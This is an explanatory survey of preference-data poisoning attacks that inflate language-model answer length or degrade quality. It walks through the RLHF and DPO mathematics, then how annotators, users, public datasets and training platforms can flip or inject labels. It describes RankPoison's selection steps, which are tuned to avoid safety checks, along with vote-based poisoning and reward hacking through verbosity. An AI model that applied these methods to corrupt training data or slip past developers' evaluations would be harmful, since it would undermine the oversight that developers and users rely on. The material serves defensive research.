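# Poisoned preference data that makes language models wordier or less useful without being noticed

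## How preference data trains a model, and who can alter it

Preference data record which of two answers to the same prompt someone preferred. Developers train chat models on these data late in the process, once the models can produce fluent text, to make their answers more helpful, truthful and harmless. Poisoning the data means altering some of the records so that the finished model behaves as the attacker wants. Much of the research looks at conspicuous outcomes, such as a model that praises a brand or gives harmful instructions when triggered. An attacker can also try to make answers longer than necessary or slightly worse, and ordinary tests may miss both changes. How far such an attack can go depends on how training turns recorded choices into behaviour and on who can alter the records.

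### From a recorded choice to a trained model

Preference data consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer marked chosen and the other rejected. In an example from *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), the prompt asks why people call Lucifer the "morning star". One answer explains that Venus shines like a bright star in the morning sky and that people came to link it with the Devil. The other states that Lucifer is a planet, and the brightest object in the night sky after the moon and the sun. A participant in Wu's study picked the first, so the record marks it as chosen, but it doesn't include the reason. If chosen answers also tend to be longer, one cannot tell from the labels alone whether people preferred them for their length or their content.

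To turn choices into numbers, developers commonly assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It supposes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r^*(x,y)$. Write $\Delta = r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)$ for the gap between the rewards of two answers. The probability of someone preferring the first is then

$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \sigma(\Delta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}},$$

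where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the gap between the two rewards matters. A gap of zero gives even odds, and a gap of 2 gives the better answer an 88% chance.

Nobody can observe $r^*$, so developers train a reward model $r_\phi$, a network that gives each answer a single score, to approximate it. With $y_w$ for the chosen answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, training minimises

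$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

The loss falls as the chosen answer's score rises above the rejected one's, so swapping the two labels makes the same pair push the scores in the opposite direction. If the reward model already scores the better answer higher by 2, a swapped pair pushes about seven times as hard as a correctly labeled one, and this push weakens as the gap closes. If a tenth of the labels on otherwise clear-cut pairs are wrong, the loss is lowest at a gap of about 2.2, so the better answer still scores higher, but by a limited margin. Wu's experiments are consistent with this. Randomly swapping 10% of the labels lowered a reward model's accuracy by less than one percentage point, while the average margin between chosen and rejected answers halved with 16% of labels swapped for a small model and 33% for a larger one.

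The next step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the language model to earn high scores from the reward model. Writing $\pi_\theta$ for the language model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the model it started from, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

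The second term, weighted by $\beta$, is a penalty that grows as the new model's probabilities move away from the old model's. Without it, the language model could learn to produce text that the reward model scores unreliably. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used this method at OpenAI to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, with about 40 contractors ranking answers to some 33,000 prompts.

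Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective by a shorter road. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the known solution of the RLHF objective, in which the best possible model for a reward $r$ is the starting model reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Turned round, this expresses the reward through the model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

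$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer and far too expensive to compute. But it depends on the prompt alone, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains of the reward is a score $s_\theta$ that comes from the language model itself,

$$s_\theta(y) = \beta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x),$$

and the loss has the same shape as the reward model's:

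$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)\big)\big].$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model because it calculates the reward from the ratio between the new and old models' probabilities for a response. An altered preference pair therefore affects the language model directly, and the developer has no reward model to test before the language model changes.

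### Flips, injections and triggers

A label flip swaps the chosen and rejected answers in an existing pair without changing their text, while injection adds new or rewritten pairs. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) points out that flipping is the more constrained attack, because the attacker is limited to comparisons already in the dataset. An attacker who wants longer answers can flip only pairs in which the longer answer was rejected, but with injection they can write a padded answer and mark it as chosen. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) treats deliberate flips separately from the errors of careless or inexpert annotators, because an attacker can pick flips that all push towards one target.

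The poisoning ratio is the share of all preference pairs that the attacker has altered. Some papers divide by the size of the original dataset instead, which makes little difference when the ratio is a few percent.

A trigger is a word or pattern in the prompt that switches the implanted behaviour on. It can be a nonsense string or something as common as "can you". A triggerless poison acts on every prompt, so if it targets length, it shifts the average length of all answers, which anyone can detect by counting words. A triggered one is harder to detect this way because it leaves most answers unchanged.

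### Who can reach the data

An annotator who only compares answers can flip labels and do nothing else. With equal workloads, one dishonest contractor among Ouyang's 40 would have controlled 2.5% of the labels. Each task asked for a ranking of four to nine answers, and the team then split each ranking into pairs, so reversing a single ranking of nine flips 36 pairs at once. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Against that much honest disagreement, a modest number of deliberate flips would be hard to pick out. Motives exist too: *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites a formal result that annotators can gain influence over the reward model by misreporting what they prefer. (Where a language model does the labelling, whoever edits its grading criteria can skew the labels as well.)

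Asking annotators to confirm their choices would not reliably reveal that someone had later changed the labels. Wu asked 50 people to compare answers and then explain their choices, but in 200 cases secretly showed them the rejected answer as if they had chosen it. They failed to notice 91% of the swaps. The participant who had picked the Venus explanation praised the rejected planet answer as "specific and accurate".

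Attackers can inject preference pairs into public datasets, which many developers reuse because collecting preferences is expensive. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) assumed an attacker who can add pairs to such a dataset but cannot control how developers train on it. They added 3,500 pairs to about 349,000 drawn from Reddit votes, and 2,000 to a dataset of 44,000, without using a trigger word. This made the trained models mention a chosen entity, such as Coca-Cola or Pfizer, in a chosen tone more often. People could plausibly overlook bad records in a public dataset. Wu recounts that a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used collection, put the wrong answer first in nearly half of its examples and was found only by manual inspection months after release.

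Users of a chat model can often vote on its answers, and developers train on the votes. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to ChatGPT in April 2025 added a reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI thinks this signal, together with other changes, helped make the model more flattering to users, and it withdrew the update within days. The problem arose without an attack, and OpenAI's offline tests missed it; their results had generally looked good. Signals from live use can also affect a model quickly. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its Composer model on them, and the tutorial site Daily Dose of DS says new versions can come as little as five hours apart. Cursor also reports that the signal is noisy and needs large batches, which should dilute any one user's influence.

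In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel, Andreas and colleagues (2025) tested what a single user could do with only prompts and votes. Such an attacker can't write the model's replies, so the attacker prompts it to flip a coin and reply with one of two sentences, for instance that a "wag" is an animal from the African jungle or that no such species exists. The attacker upvotes the false sentence whenever it comes up. The researchers mixed these votes with ordinary feedback to make 2,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned, and trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, by a method that learns from votes on single answers instead of pairs.

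Before training, the model picked the false claim in 5% of two-choice questions. After training, it did so in 51%, and in 65% when the attacker had added the target question to the coin-flip prompt. An attacker with privileged access to write the training examples directly raised the rate to 97%. Scores on a short general-knowledge benchmark barely changed. Mixing in ordinary feedback did little to weaken the attack. With false financial headlines, 1,000 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones raised the success rate from 32% to 73%.

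Free-form answers were much harder to change. When asked open questions about the invented animals or the false headlines, the model still answered from its earlier training, even with 40% of the data poisoned. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, 16% of its answers repeated the planted claims. A repeat with DPO gave 11% on the two-choice questions and 5% on open ones. Hilel and colleagues call this comparable to their main result, although it is plainly weaker. The exception was insecure code, where the planted flaw appeared in 60% of open-ended answers with only 200 poisoned examples. The researchers suggest that strengthening a habit the model already has is easier than teaching it something that contradicts its knowledge. Length seems to be such a habit, since any model already gives answers of varying length and a user could upvote the long ones, but the experiment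 did not test this.

A training platform has the widest access. Many developers hand their preference data to ready-made RLHF software, and Entezami and Naseh (2025), in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, built an attack into such software. A classifier looks for pairs on a topic that interests the attacker. If it finds any, the platform flips some or all of their labels before training the reward model. It doesn't alter jobs without such pairs. In their test, the customer wanted to reduce hate speech, and the classifier marked a quarter of the dataset's 6,192 pairs as containing hate speech.

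| Flipped share of the targeted pairs | Poisoning ratio (approx.) | Accuracy, DistilBERT reward model | Accuracy, GPT-2 reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (clean) | 0% | 65.7% | 66.7% |
| 25% | 6% | 63.7% | 65.6% |
| 50% | 13% | 62.7% | 66.0% |
| 75% | 19% | 59.9% | 63.0% |
| 100% | 25% | 59.1% | 63.4% |

Even with every targeted label reversed, the larger reward model lost only about three points. The poisoned reward models generally gave higher scores than the clean ones to a test set full of hateful text. When the researchers trained three sizes of GPT-2 against them, the clean reward model tended to score the resulting answers lower, though not consistently. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and no human read the answers, so the study is better evidence that the attack can be carried out from start to finish than of how much it would harm a current model.

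Preference data can also be skewed without altering any labels. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) prepared a starting model that answered prompts containing "can you" with either a good answer that included the word "AI" or a poor answer that didn't. A judge ranking the answers on quality then produced a dataset in which an answer with the keyword beat one without it in 41% of pairs and lost in 0.1%. RLHF and DPO both raised the share of answers with the keyword from 19% to nearly all. A supplier of base models could in principle tie padding to quality in the same way, but the study tested biases toward keywords, brands, propaganda and self-serving goals, not length.

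The routes also differ in how much of the data an attacker can see. Entezami and Naseh observe that earlier attacks often assume direct access to the entire preference dataset. An attacker needs to see the whole dataset to work out which few flips will do the most damage. A platform can see all of it, as can anyone who downloads a public dataset, although the downloader still has to get an altered copy to the developer. Annotators see only their own batch, and users see only their own conversations. These two positions are the easiest to obtain, but results from attacks that search the whole dataset probably overstate what an attacker could do from them. Someone in either position could still follow a fixed rule, such as always favouring the longer answer.

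### Two separate harms

In length inflation, an attacker makes a model's answers longer while adding little or no content. In quality degradation, an attacker makes the answers less helpful, less truthful or worse at following instructions. To show that an attacker caused either change, researchers need a clean baseline, meaning a model trained in the same way on the unaltered data, because models can be wordy without an attack. Ouyang and colleagues noted that InstructGPT sometimes gave "long hedging answers to simple questions".

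Either harm can occur without the other. Suppose a poisoned model answers the morning-star question with the Venus explanation, then restates it and adds a general remark about symbolism. The answer is still correct and relevant, but it takes three times as long to read. RankPoison, an attack that flips selected labels so that longer answers win, aims for this kind of result. The insecure code in *LLM Hypnosis* is the opposite case. The planted flaw is a single setting, `verify=False`, which turns off the check that a program is connected to the genuine server and so lets an eavesdropper read or change the traffic. The secure version of the code is just as concise, so a developer who monitored only the length of answers would not notice the flaw.

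## Length bias in preference data and reward models

An attacker who wants longer answers can often exploit a length bias that preference data and reward models already have. Length bias is a tendency to score longer answers higher (or lower) than their content warrants. A longer answer is often better and deserves a higher score. In the earlier example of why people call Lucifer the "morning star", an answer could add that *lucifer* is Latin for "light-bringer" and that the Romans used it as a name for Venus, which would make the answer longer and more informative. Stating the Venus explanation twice would only make the answer longer, and a reward model that raises the score for the repetition has a length bias.

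Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give a formal version of this distinction. They call a feature of an answer spurious if the true reward does not, on average, depend on it once one holds the prompt and the answer's other features fixed. With $\ell(y)$ for the length of an answer and $\phi(y)$ for its other features, length is spurious if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r^*(x,y) \mid x, \phi(y), \ell(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[r^*(x,y) \mid x, \phi(y)\big].$$

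This test is hard to apply because nobody can observe $r^*$ and no list of other features is complete. Length also tends to correlate with other traits. Lamparth and colleagues studied 14,375 responses from eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum. Other users had judged the writer of each post to be at fault. Responses that took the writer's side were about 125 characters shorter, after adjustment for the model and the prompt. Anyone who favours longer responses to such posts is therefore partly favouring candour. For reasons like this, the researchers treat length as partly informative about quality.

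*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 analysis by Hu and colleagues that separates how desirable a response is, which includes whether it is correct, from how densely it packs information. Padding leaves a correct answer correct but lowers its information density, whereas a fuller answer adds information along with the words. This suggests a workable test, which is to hold correctness fixed, change only the density, and see whether the score changes.

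### How much of RLHF's gain came from length

Researchers noticed early that RLHF makes answers longer, but they mostly dismissed this as a by-product of the training algorithm. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect on three datasets with the 7-billion-parameter Llama model. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to general questions. Stack contains pairs of answers to technical questions, ranked by upvotes. In RLCD, a language model wrote both replies in each pair, one under instructions that made it less helpful, so the labels required no human judgement. The table gives lengths in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes.

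| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean length before and after RLHF | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Total reward gain from RLHF | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Non-length reward gain | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
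| Non-length share of the total | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

To measure the correlation, the researchers sampled eight answers to each prompt and compared their lengths with their scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that the score rises in a straight line with length, and 0 would mean that there is no linear relation. In WebGPT, the reward model's scores followed length closely, although the longer answer won only 55.7% of the pairs. The trained reward model picked the winner about six percentage points more often than that.

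The non-length reward gain is an estimate of how much RLHF would have raised the reward if answers had stayed the same length. Singhal and colleagues sorted answers from before and after training into buckets 20 tokens wide, took the difference in average reward within each bucket, and averaged these differences, weighting each bucket by the number of answers in it:

$$\text{NRG} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\big(\bar r_b^{\,\text{after}} - \bar r_b^{\,\text{before}}\big).$$

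On WebGPT, only 2.0% of the reward gain remained after controlling for length. RLHF had raised the reward almost entirely by moving answers into length buckets that already scored higher, rather than by improving answers of a given length. The 2.0% figure is fragile because few buckets held answers from both before and after training. A second run with a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model gave more overlap, and the remaining share was 15.1% on WebGPT, 56.5% on Stack and 19.1% on RLCD. Stack's share may be higher partly because the starting model's answers there were already close to the length limit and had little room to grow.

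Singhal and colleagues then threw out the reward model and rewarded length alone. Their formula did not simply favour the longest answer. It set a target length $L$ of 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD, and paid less the further an answer fell from it on either side:

$$r_{\text{len}}(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\ell(y)}{L} - 1\right|.$$

A panel of simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models, compared the trained models' answers with the starting model's. Models rewarded only for length won 56% of the comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD, while ordinary RLHF won 58%, 58% and 63%. The simulated annotators may favour longer answers, but that can't explain the whole result. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons, even though these answers averaged 141 tokens, against 118 for the model rewarded for length.

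The penalty for moving away from the starting model seems to matter. Without it, the length-only models had win rates of only 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty discourages repetitive filler, which the starting model would rarely write, so the model learns to reach the target length with more descriptive answers. With the penalty, a reward that measured only length produced models that looked about as good as those from ordinary RLHF.

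### Where the length rule comes from

The researchers traced the bias mainly to the reward model. They altered the RLHF stage in several ways, for instance by strengthening the penalty or leaving long answers out of training, but in every run that worked, the answers were still longer than the starting model's. DPO also lengthened answers, from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD.

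To see how a reward model learns to prefer longer answers, Singhal and colleagues trained one for five passes over the data and recorded the average margin between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers in each pair. Most margins stayed close to zero, so the model learned little from most pairs. When it scored one answer much higher than the other, that answer was usually the longer one, whether or not people had chosen it. They conclude that a small set of easy pairs may teach the model to prefer longer answers, a rule it then applies everywhere.

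Some of their other results complicate this account. When they trained reward models on what they call the low-confidence examples, about half of the data, the scores still had correlations with length of 0.67, 0.31 and 0.57. They also discarded pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at every length gap. This reduced the correlation to about zero on WebGPT and Stack but left it at 0.62 on RLCD, so the imbalance in the labels explains much of the bias in the first two datasets and little of it in the third. On WebGPT, the reward model trained on balanced data was right only 52.6% of the time, barely better than chance, which suggests that there was little for it to learn apart from length.

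The direction of the bias depends on what the labels reward. The same team's reward model for harmlessness gave scores that correlated with answer length at about −0.3, presumably because short refusals are usually harmless. RLHF with this model did not lengthen answers.

Newer preference datasets often consist entirely of text from language models, which adds another cause of length bias. Developers commonly build them by collecting answers from many models and having another model rank them. A cheaper method uses just two models and always marks the larger one's answer as chosen. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on the same prompts.

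| Source of the chosen and rejected answers | Chosen answer longer | Median difference in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Many models, ranked by a judge | 55.25% | 64 |
| Qwen3-4B over Qwen3-0.6B | 81.66% | 510 |
| Gemma2-27B over Gemma2-9B | 86.96% | 723 |
| OLMo2-7B over OLMo2-1B | 47.72% | 0 |
| OLMo2-32B over OLMo2-1B | 43.84% | −8 |

Curci and colleagues also prove why the two-model method carries this risk. Let a feature, such as the use of bullet points, appear in a share $p_c$ of the chosen model's answers and $p_r$ of the rejected model's. Someone who looks only at this feature, and guesses when it doesn't separate the answers, will identify the chosen one with probability

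$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|.$$

If one model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the other in 30%, bullet points alone identify the chosen answer 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models does not help, because every pair repeats the same difference. With a larger pool of models, the differences can partly cancel out. Length identifies the chosen answer in a similar way, as the Qwen and Gemma rows show. The OLMo rows show that a larger model doesn't always write more.

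Even a weak length signal in the labels can have a large effect, because training a language model against a reward reinforces whatever raises the reward, and writing more is an easier way to raise it than reasoning better. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), lists verbosity among the surface features that this training amplifies.

### Which way current reward models lean

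Developers have since tried to remove the preference for long answers, and in some cases they seem to have overcorrected. Fein and colleagues tested a 2023 reward model built on the small language model DeBERTa, and four newer ones that score far higher on current benchmarks. Three of the newer models are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, and the fourth is from the Allen Institute for AI.

The main test used grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark. For each problem, a language model wrote a correct answer, averaging 171 words, and an incorrect one, averaging 184. It then rewrote the correct answer to be much more verbose, averaging 477 words. The researchers counted how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one. If length had no influence, the concise and verbose versions would outscore the incorrect answer equally often. The table also gives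 the correlation between length and reward in three other settings.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer wins | Verbose correct answer wins | Correlation, answers to mixed prompts | Correlation within a prompt, chat | Correlation within a prompt, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.47 | 0.09 | −0.02 |
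| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.30 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.37 | −0.06 | 0.03 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

On the maths test, the length bias did reverse between the older DeBERTa model and the four newer ones. The DeBERTa model could not tell a concise correct answer from an incorrect one, but it gave the verbose version the higher score 84% of the time. All four newer models did worse when the correct answer was verbose, by between 7.5 and 25 percentage points. Part of this drop could reflect real mistakes introduced when a model stretched the solutions to almost three times their length. Fein and colleagues attribute the drop to training data that developers had curated to remove the older bias.

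The newer models mark down correct maths answers that are very verbose, but this reversal does not extend to long answers in general. Across the mixed prompts of RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, score correlated positively with length for all five models. Those correlations pool answers to different prompts and include any justified preference for fuller answers, so they are weak evidence of bias on their own. Correlations within each prompt are closer to RLHF, where answers to the same prompt compete for reward. On chat prompts, three of the four newer models still gave longer answers slightly higher scores, and AllenAI's gave them slightly lower ones. On maths problems with unpadded answers, all four correlations were close to zero.

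*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also reports that standard reward models gave clearly lower scores to longer maths answers. However, it averaged scores across different problems, and harder problems tend to need longer solutions, so problem difficulty may explain some of the pattern.

A reward model's mild preference for longer chat answers can be enough to lengthen a language model's answers a great deal. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on chat prompts using Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the reward models that gave lower scores to verbose maths answers. The average answer on Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of difficult chat prompts, doubled from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens, while the model's score rose from 77.2 to 90.6. On the AlpacaEval chat benchmark, the smaller Qwen3-4B's answers grew from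 737 to 1,993 tokens and its score fell from 40.1 to 33.9. The paper uses "length inflation" for any needless growth in length, whether or not an attacker caused it.

Most of the added length was unnecessary. When Li and colleagues scaled down the reward for longer answers, the 8B model reached a higher score, 92.8, with 1,178 tokens. They attribute the growth to the reward model's length bias, but they did not separate the effect of that bias from the effect of the training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

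### How a few flips could strengthen the bias

A simple calculation can illustrate how a poison would use this bias. It is not an experimental result. Suppose that one answer in every pair is longer by the same amount, and that the two differ in no other way that a reward model could detect. The reward model can then learn only a single number, the length term $w$, which is how much higher it scores the longer answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the longer answer wins with probability $\sigma(w)$. The training loss is lowest when this probability equals the share $p$ of pairs that the longer answer wins in the data, so

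$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

In the WebGPT data, the longer answer wins 55.7% of pairs, so the length term is $\ln(0.557/0.443) = 0.23$. If an attacker flips 5% of all pairs, choosing only pairs in which the shorter answer had won, the longer answer's share rises to 60.7% and the length term almost doubles, to $\ln(0.607/0.393) = 0.43$. In a dataset the size of WebGPT, with 19,600 pairs, this would take 980 flips. The flips are effective because the attacker chooses which pairs to flip. If careless annotators reversed 5% of the labels at random, the longer answer's share would drop slightly, to 55.1%, and the length term would fall to 0.21.

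Training the language model can magnify the change, because the optimum of the RLHF objective is the starting model reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$. If the starting model is equally likely to give either answer and $\beta$ is 0.1, the clean length term would make the long answer about 10 times as likely as the short one, and the poisoned term about 77 times as likely. Actual training may not reach this optimum, and real answers come in more than two lengths, so these figures only show the direction and rough scale of the effect.

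The effect of the same 5% of flips depends on the starting bias. The following figures come from applying the formula to the other datasets, assuming that the shorter answer won every pair the longer one did not.

| Dataset | Length term, clean | Length term after flipping 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Stack | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| RLCD | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Many models, ranked by a judge | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-4B over Qwen3-0.6B | 1.49 | 1.87 |
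| OLMo2-32B over OLMo2-1B | −0.25 | −0.05 |

In the OLMo2 data, shorter answers win more often, and an attacker who used all the flips would cancel most of that preference without creating one for longer answers. The Qwen3 data already favour longer answers so strongly that the poison raises the term by only a quarter. Switching from the judged answers to the Qwen3 pair, with no attacker, raises the term about six times as much as poisoning the judged data does. A strong preference for length is therefore poor evidence of poisoning without a clean baseline for comparison.

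Length gaps also vary between real pairs, contrary to the assumption that they are equal. If Singhal and colleagues are right that a reward model learns the length rule mostly from a few easy pairs, an attacker might do better to flip pairs with a large length gap than just any pair in which the shorter answer won.

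## Making answers longer by flipping labels

*RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023; presented at ACL 2024) introduced RankPoison, the main published attack that lengthens a model's answers through its preference data. The attacker can only flip labels, as an annotator could. The attacker tries to make answers longer while keeping the model about as safe as before, since a developer would probably notice if safety training stopped working.

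### How RankPoison chooses its flips

The attack selects pairs in three steps. It first keeps only the pairs in which the rejected answer is longer, so $\ell(y_w) < \ell(y_l)$.

The second step, the quality filter, drops the pairs whose flips would do the most damage to safety. It uses a clean reward model $R$, trained on the unaltered labels, to calculate how much a flip would change the training loss on each pair. If $d = R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)$ is the gap between the two scores, the loss is $-\log\sigma(d)$ before the flip and $-\log\sigma(-d)$ after it. Since $\sigma(d)/\sigma(-d) = e^{d}$, the two losses differ by exactly $d$. The quality filter score is the size of that difference:

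$$\text{QFS} = \big|R(x,y_l) - R(x,y_w)\big|.$$

A low score means the clean reward model rates the two answers about equally. The attacker keeps the pairs with the lowest scores, up to a fraction $a$ of the whole dataset.

The third step ranks the remaining pairs by their length gap, which Wang and colleagues call the maximum disparity score:

$$\text{MDS} = \ell(y_l) - \ell(y_w).$$

The attacker flips the pairs with the largest gaps until the poisoning ratio reaches a chosen value $b$. In the main experiment, $a$ was 25% and $b$ was 5%.

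The following table applies the steps to five invented pairs. The attacker keeps two pairs after the filter and flips one.

| Pair | Length, chosen | Length, rejected | Clean score, chosen | Clean score, rejected | QFS | MDS | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 1.5 | 1.1 | – | – | Dropped in step 1 |
| B | 30 | 180 | 3.0 | −1.0 | 4.0 | 150 | Dropped in step 2 |
| C | 45 | 110 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 65 | **Flipped** |
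| D | 50 | 70 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 20 | Kept, not flipped |
| E | 40 | 90 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 50 | Dropped in step 2 |

Pair B has by far the largest length gap, but it could be a short refusal next to detailed harmful instructions. Flipping its label would then reward both length and harmful compliance. Pair C could be two refusals, one wordier than the other. In that case, flipping its label would mostly reward the extra words.

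### What flipping 5% of the labels did

Wang and colleagues used PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of about 330,000 pairs with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained only on the harmlessness labels, so a 5% poisoning ratio meant about 16,500 flipped labels. They taught LLaMA-7B to follow instructions, then trained it against the reward model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common RLHF algorithm.

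For comparison, they also flipped a random 5%, chosen only from pairs in which the rejected answer was longer. This amounts to RankPoison's first step without the other two. To measure harm, they used BeaverDam-7B, a moderation model that estimates the probability of each of 14 kinds of harm, and counted an answer as harmful if any probability exceeded 0.5.

| | Mean length in tokens | Longer than the clean baseline's answer | Harmful answers | Reward model's accuracy on safety |
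|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean baseline | 63.10 | – | 7.41% | 69.92% |
| Random flips | 73.51 | 57.09% | 13.65% | 69.86% |
| RankPoison | 85.63 | 73.10% | 9.90% | 68.95% |
| RankPoison without the quality filter | 116.12 | 82.41% | 16.67% | 65.76% |

RankPoison lengthened the average answer by 36%, about twice as much as random label flips did. Much of the added text in the published examples is repetition. When asked how to hotwire a car, the clean baseline refused in 88 tokens and suggested calling a towing service. The poisoned model also refused and gave similar advice, but took 136 tokens and used the phrase "against the law" three times.

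Wang and colleagues describe the effect on safety as slight. The share of harmful answers nevertheless rose by a third, from 7.41% to 9.90%. The clean reward model did not register this rise, and its average score for the answers went up from 2.54 to 2.69. A developer who checked only that average would have concluded that the poisoned model was a little safer. (A separate comparison by GPT-4 found no loss of helpfulness.)

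The quality filter is the main limit on the attack's effects. Without it, the average answer grew by 84% and the share of harmful answers more than doubled. An attacker who uses the filter gives up more than half of the possible extra length to keep the model relatively safe.

An outside attacker may not have a clean reward model. Wang and colleagues tried BeaverDam-7B instead and filtered on the difference between its harmfulness scores for the two answers. The attack still worked. Answers averaged 90.76 tokens, and 8.31% were harmful. The low harm figure is partly circular because the same moderation model chose the flips and judged the results. The reward model's accuracy on safety fell further than in the main run, to 65.40%.

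### Other ratios, models and targets

Wang and colleagues also tried poisoning ratios of 1%, 3%, 10% and 20%. At 1%, the poisoned model gave the longer answer on fewer than half of the prompts, so the attack failed. It worked at 3%, which they take as the minimum, though they tried nothing between 1% and 3%. Above 5%, the share of longer answers fell noticeably.

They attribute this fall to the quality filter, which still kept only 25% of the dataset. At a ratio of 20%, the attacker has to flip four-fifths of the pairs that pass the filter and can no longer be selective about length gaps. This explains why the additional flips would achieve little, but not why the total effect would shrink. The third step always works down the same ranked list, so the flips at 10% include all those at 5%. Perhaps the additional flips interfered with the earlier ones, or perhaps the result varies from one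 training run to the next. The published tables give no spread across repeated runs, so they don't show whether either explanation is right.

Further runs used a different model, dataset or method of generating answers. The main results use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, whereas sampling picks tokens at random according to their probabilities.

| Setting | Mean length, clean | Mean length, random flips | Mean length, RankPoison | Longer than clean (RankPoison) | Harmful answers, clean → RankPoison |
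|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B with sampling | 72.88 | 83.48 | 97.30 | 70.87% | 7.28% → 10.30% |
| LLaMA-13B | 68.28 | 76.26 | 84.53 | 73.69% | 4.71% → 5.37% |
| hh-rlhf, harmlessness part | 42.34 | 42.49 | 55.12 | 69.11% | 20.75% → 20.42% |
| OPT-6.7B | 54.58 | 56.56 | 60.89 | 50.20% | Not given |

On hh-rlhf, a preference dataset from Anthropic, randomly flipping labels had almost no effect on answer length, while RankPoison lengthened answers by 30% without making more of them harmful. The increase was 24% with LLaMA-13B and 36% with the 7B model.

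The attack was weakest on OPT-6.7B, an older open model from Meta. Average answer length rose by 12%, but the poisoned model's answer was longer on only half of the prompts. Ordinary safety training had also failed on this model, with 40.97% of its answers harmful even when the labels were clean. The poison hardly changed the OPT reward model either, which scored the longer answer higher in 39.00% of test pairs before the attack and 40.16% after it. A model that learns little from its preference data may also learn little from the poisoned part.

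Longer training did not remove the effect of the poisoning. When Wang and colleagues extended the PPO stage from one pass over the prompts to two or three, the answers grew longer and fewer of them were harmful. Training the reward model for longer did not have the same effect, and answers were longest when it was trained for the default two passes.

The selection method also works for targets other than length. In another run, the researchers flipped 5% of the labels in favour of answers with more exclamation marks. The frequency of exclamation marks in the model's answers rose from 1.70% in the clean baseline to 76.31%, far more than any change in length. Poisoning can evidently establish a habit that the model barely had before.

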